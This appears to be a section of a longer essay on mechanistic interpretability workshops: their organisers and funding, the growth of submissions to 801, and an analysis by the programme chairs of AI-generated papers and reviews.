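The first workshop was held in Vienna on 27 July 2024. David Bau and Asma Ghandeharioun gave talks, and Chris Olah spoke remotely. The panel included Naomi Saphra, whose history of the word "mechanistic" appeared a few months later. The organisers wrote on the website of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) that industry and academia were working in fairly separate circles, with different notation and terms, and that they wanted to bring the two together. When they discussed activation patching, they cited the NLP work from 2020 that Nanda had overlooked in his earlier guide.

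They also asked for cases in which mechanistic methods won a "fair fight" against simpler ones, the kind of comparison that later led Nanda's team at Google DeepMind to change direction. They welcomed negative results, free software and tutorials, and gave ARENA's course materials as an example of a useful tutorial. Three papers shared $1,750 in prizes, and the organisers were evidently willing to reward people who questioned the field's methods. Third prize went to *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, and one of two honourable mentions went to a paper on the problems that counterfactuals pose for interpreting networks.

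The second edition was in San Diego on 7 December 2025. The speakers were Olah, Been Kim of Google DeepMind and Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third edition, put attendance at over 600. They planned that edition, held in Seoul in July 2026, partly as a debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

The table shows where the organisers of the first two editions worked or studied. The 2025 column is based on the website of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025).

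| Type of employer | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| University | Fazl Barez (Oxford), Mor Geva (Tel Aviv), Max Tegmark (MIT), Lawrence Chan and Kayo Yin (UC Berkeley) | Fazl Barez (Oxford), Martin Wattenberg and Andrew Lee (Harvard), Andy Arditi (Northeastern), Anna Soligo (Imperial), Kayo Yin (UC Berkeley) |
| Company | Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind) | Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind), Julius Adebayo (Guide Labs) |
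| AI safety nonprofit | None | Stefan Heimersheim (FAR.AI), Lawrence Chan (METR), Matthew Wearden (MATS) |
| Independent research group | Atticus Geiger (Pr(AI)²R) | Atticus Geiger (Pr(AI)²R) |

The website also names Jemima Jones as operations lead, and the official NeurIPS programme adds Sarah Wiegreffe, Saphra's co-author. Wattenberg also holds a post at Google DeepMind. Five of the seven 2024 organisers returned in 2025.

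Several of these people have received money from the movement. Geiger's group and Wattenberg received the grants already described, and Open Philanthropy gave Nanda $70,000 for independent interpretability research. That brings the research grants counted so far to about $4.1 million. Wearden was the London director of MATS, and Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Adebayo and Wiegreffe instead came to the subject through academic research on explanation and language. The committee seems to mix the field's different groups, with AI safety organisations well represented.

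### From 143 submissions to 801

*An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), written by the programme chairs of the third edition, gives the submission counts for the three editions as 143, 320 and 801. The number more than doubled each time, and the second increase took seven months. If it doubled twice more, the workshop would receive about 3,200 papers, roughly as many as ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, received in 2022.

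Between its first two editions, the workshop grew no faster than the conferences that hosted it. ICML's acceptance figures for 2024 imply about 9,500 submissions to the main conference, and NeurIPS had about 21,575 in 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *NeurIPS 2025*. The workshop's submissions came to about 1.5% of the main conference's total in both years. The workshop was large for its kind in 2025, but not exceptionally so. UniReps (2025), a NeurIPS workshop on similarities between the representations that different networks learn, had 205 submissions.

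The increase in 2026 was much steeper, and the workshop very probably grew faster than its host conference. At the earlier ratio of workshop papers to main conference papers, 801 workshop papers would correspond to about 53,000 papers at the main conference, two and a half times as many as NeurIPS had received for its previous meeting.

Part of the increase came from people working alone. About 9% of submissions had a single author in 2024, which is roughly 13 papers. By 2026 the share was 24%, or about 192 papers. The contribution of solo papers to the total growth was therefore

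(192 − 13) / (801 − 143) = 179 / 658 ≈ 27%

or a little over a quarter. Papers with two or more authors still rose from about 130 to about 609, so the workshop would have grown more than fourfold without any solo papers at all.

Individuals also submitted more papers each. In 2024, about 6% of submissions had a first author who was also first author of another submission. In 2026 the share was 19%, and one person was first author of six. Arditi and colleagues attribute the growth partly to a young field attracting more people and partly to AI tools that make papers easier to produce, but do not try to separate the two effects.

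### Papers that read as machine-written

The three chairs noticed the problem when they read the abstracts. They are specialists in the subject, but they often could not tell what an abstract claimed even after reading it three times. They decided to run every submission and review from the three editions through Pangram, a commercial program that looks for patterns typical of text from language models.

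Pangram scores a document in chunks. The chairs flagged each chunk that scored above 0.75 and recorded the percentage of flagged chunks in each paper. They found more apparently AI-generated writing in later editions. Single-author papers and papers from repeat first authors also had more of it than submissions as a whole. Papers that read as heavily AI-generated were much less likely to be accepted. Over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop singled out as the best, had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged.

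Before reviewing began, the chairs also used Pangram to flag abstracts that scored as heavily AI-generated. A second automated screen checked for invented references. A chair then read each flagged paper and rejected it only if the abstract was incomprehensible or the references were egregiously false. They rejected 59 papers this way, about 7% of the total. These papers had some of the highest AI scores, but that result is partly circular because the chairs had used those scores to find many of them. The difference in AI scores between accepted papers and those rejected after review is better evidence, because it does not depend on the screen in the same way.

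Reviewers also used AI. In 2024 nearly all the reviews read as human-written, but in 2026 half had at least one flagged chunk, and 17% consisted entirely of flagged chunks. Papers that read as AI-generated received an average recommendation of 3.82 from reviews that also read as AI-generated, compared with 3.08 from human-written reviews. The chairs found 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had at least one review of each kind, and on these the AI-generated reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. The sample is small, but because both kinds of review covered the same papers, it rules out the explanation that AI-generated reviews went to better papers.

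Pangram measures style, so its scores don't show who did the research. A researcher with weak English might do careful experiments, let a language model write them up, and get a high score. Someone else could have an agent run a careless experiment, rewrite the paper by hand, and get a low one. The detector can also make mistakes, and its makers gave the study free computing credits. The lower acceptance rate doesn't prove that AI assistance makes research worse, since people who submit many papers quickly may take less care, and reviewers may dislike the style itself.

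Arditi and colleagues think AI can improve research, and that even research done without a human in the loop may soon be worth reading, so they do not want to ban it. But they want authors to know what is in their papers and be able to defend it. Their main proposal is to publish authors' names on every submission after review, including rejected ones, as ICLR already does. Nearly everyone they contacted who had written a high-scoring abstract refused to let them show the text, which suggests that publicity might deter some people.

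Limits on submissions are another option. A commenter on the analysis described new rules at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, where single-author submissions had increased 13-fold in a year. Each author's annual budget covers two solo papers, while a paper with nine authors uses a ninth of each person's budget. Active reviewers and editors get twice as much.

### What submissions reveal about support

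The increase shows that many more people want their names on papers in this field, but not who pays them. Each submission adds one to the count, whether it comes from a Google engineer, a doctoral student on a public grant, a MATS fellow, or someone with no funding who asked an AI agent to write it over a weekend.

The 801 papers also include work accepted or under review elsewhere. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited papers already accepted by the main conference and papers under review at NeurIPS, as well as unpublished work. Some of the 801 would have been written and published without the workshop.

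A better measure of support would be the number of people who can do the work that is still scarce. The workshop had room for only about 200 posters in Seoul, so the chairs created a virtual poster category for other papers that were good enough. Finding more competent reviewers is harder. The organisers recruited reviewers through an open form, and the chairs' results suggest that some volunteers had a language model do their reviewing. If AI keeps making papers easier to produce, submissions could keep rising even if the number of well-supported researchers stays the same.

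Attendance is more informative because attending takes time and usually money. The 2025 figure of over 600 fits a field with hundreds of active researchers, though it will include visitors from other subjects. It is little help in determining who paid for them to attend.

### Who pays for the meetings

Such workshops need little money because the conference provides the room and volunteers do the reviewing. NeurIPS (2025) gives each workshop some free registrations but does not pay for organisers' or speakers' travel, and some workshops have raised outside money for speakers. Companies help pay for the conferences themselves. Google, for instance, was a Diamond Sponsor of ICML 2026 and took part in 27 of its workshops, according to Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026).

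It is unclear who provided the $1,750 in prizes at the first mechanistic workshop, but the sum was small enough that a few organisers could have paid it themselves. The organisers' time was probably worth far more than the prizes. Google pays Nanda's salary, universities pay the professors, and MATS pays Wearden, mostly with Coefficient's money. Effective altruism's largest contribution to the workshops therefore probably comes through the organisers it employs and the authors it trains.

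Direct grants are better documented for two related meetings. The organisers of the first Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision, planned for the leading computer-vision conference CVPR, asked for money on Manifund. Although the field's name came from research on image networks, they knew of no earlier such workshop at a vision conference. They thought language had attracted more interpretability research because safety concerns were more closely tied to language models. Most of the organisers were at MIT, Berkeley, Oxford and Northeastern, and one worked for Adobe.

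Nanda, one of the site's regrantors, had suggested that they apply, and gave them $1,500. He wrote that workshops help people meet collaborators and introduce junior researchers to senior ones, but that this one "will happen regardless". The money was for extras such as a dinner for speakers and organisers.

Nanda gave another $1,500 to the first Actionable Interpretability workshop, at ICML in July 2025, according to his Manifund profile. By comparison, he gave $55,000 to a single four-to-six-month project to improve sparse autoencoders. Even a donor who values workshops can support them with very small sums, because others pay most of the costs.

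The organisers of the actionable workshop wanted researchers to show that their findings could improve the design, training or use of AI systems. Three of the seven organisers were at the Technion, where Yonatan Belinkov's group works. ICML's published programme included talks on healthcare and NDIF, and a poster on using sparse autoencoders to study a radiology model. Nanda was an author of three posters. Another poster, on a benchmark for comparing mechanistic methods, had 23 presenters, including Belinkov, Bau, Geiger and Wiegreffe. By then, the researchers who had once complained about one another's citations were writing papers together. A second edition followed on 9 October 2026 at COLM, a conference on language models, according to the website of the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2026).

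In 2025, NeurIPS also hosted CogInterp, a workshop on cognitive interpretability, on the same day as the mechanistic interpretability workshop. Its organisers wanted to use theories from cognitive science to describe how a model reasons, at a level between its behaviour and its circuits. They invited psychologists, linguists, neuroscientists and philosophers as well as computer scientists. NeurIPS's funding rules applied to the organisers of this workshop too.

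The New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, or NEMI, is independent of the large conferences. Bau and Tegmark were the senior organisers of the first one, at Northeastern University in August 2024, and students from Northeastern, Harvard, MIT and Mannheim ran it with them, according to NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024). Submissions are abstracts of up to 500 words and can cover already published work, so NEMI's submission counts are even less comparable with those of a main conference.

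In August 2026 NEMI moved to Boston University, where it had over 100 submissions and nearly 300 attendees. Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026) names two sponsors, Goodfire and the Enigma Project, which is a Stanford initiative in computational neuroscience and AI. Neither is an effective-altruist funder. Goodfire is a startup that needs to recruit specialists, so it has an obvious reason to sponsor a workshop they attend, and neuroscientists have an interest in the methods. The 2026 panel discussed what interpretability could do for the natural sciences, whereas one of the two panels in 2024 was about keeping AI safe and beneficial.

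### Whether researchers still need the movement's venues

The field now fairly clearly has publication venues that don't depend on effective altruism. A researcher with no connection to the movement can submit a paper for double-blind review, present it at an ICML or NeurIPS workshop and get credit for it. Someone who wants a formal publication can submit to a main conference, a journal or BlackboxNLP. These options would remain if LessWrong and the Alignment Forum closed.

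The forums are still useful for announcements and quick discussion, which conferences don't serve well. Nanda and his co-organisers announced the first workshop on the Alignment Forum, and the programme chairs posted their analysis of AI-generated papers on LessWrong, where readers could discuss it at once. Some gatherings are also still private. The Vienna workshop was open to anyone registered, but its evening social required an invitation, which anyone could apply for. Informal meetings matter for jobs and collaborations, and newcomers can still have fewer useful contacts even when their papers are reviewed on equal terms.

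The organisers' ties to AI safety could also affect what the workshop accepts. They write the call for papers, invite the speakers and choose the prizewinners. Double-blind review hides who wrote a paper but not its subject, so organisers worried about AI risk could still favour topics that appeal to them. The 2024 call is somewhat reassuring because it covered work that doesn't require a view about catastrophe: basic questions about networks, models of vision and protein folding, and criticism of existing methods.

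The older NLP community has kept its own main venue, BlackboxNLP. Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues (2025) edited the papers from its November 2025 meeting in Suzhou, published as *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop*. BlackboxNLP publishes proceedings, which helps students who need citable publications, while the mechanistic workshop lets authors publish the same work elsewhere later. Researchers would therefore have a practical reason to choose between them even without the old quarrels. The workshops' subjects overlap more than they used to; for example, one paper in the 2025 proceedings introduces a benchmark for the interpretability of sparse autoencoders.

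The organisers overlap as well. Wiegreffe helped to run both the mechanistic workshop at NeurIPS and the actionable workshop at ICML. Geva has helped to organise both series. Saphra and Aaron Mueller, an editor of the BlackboxNLP volume, were on the senior committee for NEMI (2026). If every organiser from an AI safety nonprofit withdrew, the remaining researchers would have more work, but enough of them have run such meetings to keep the workshops going.
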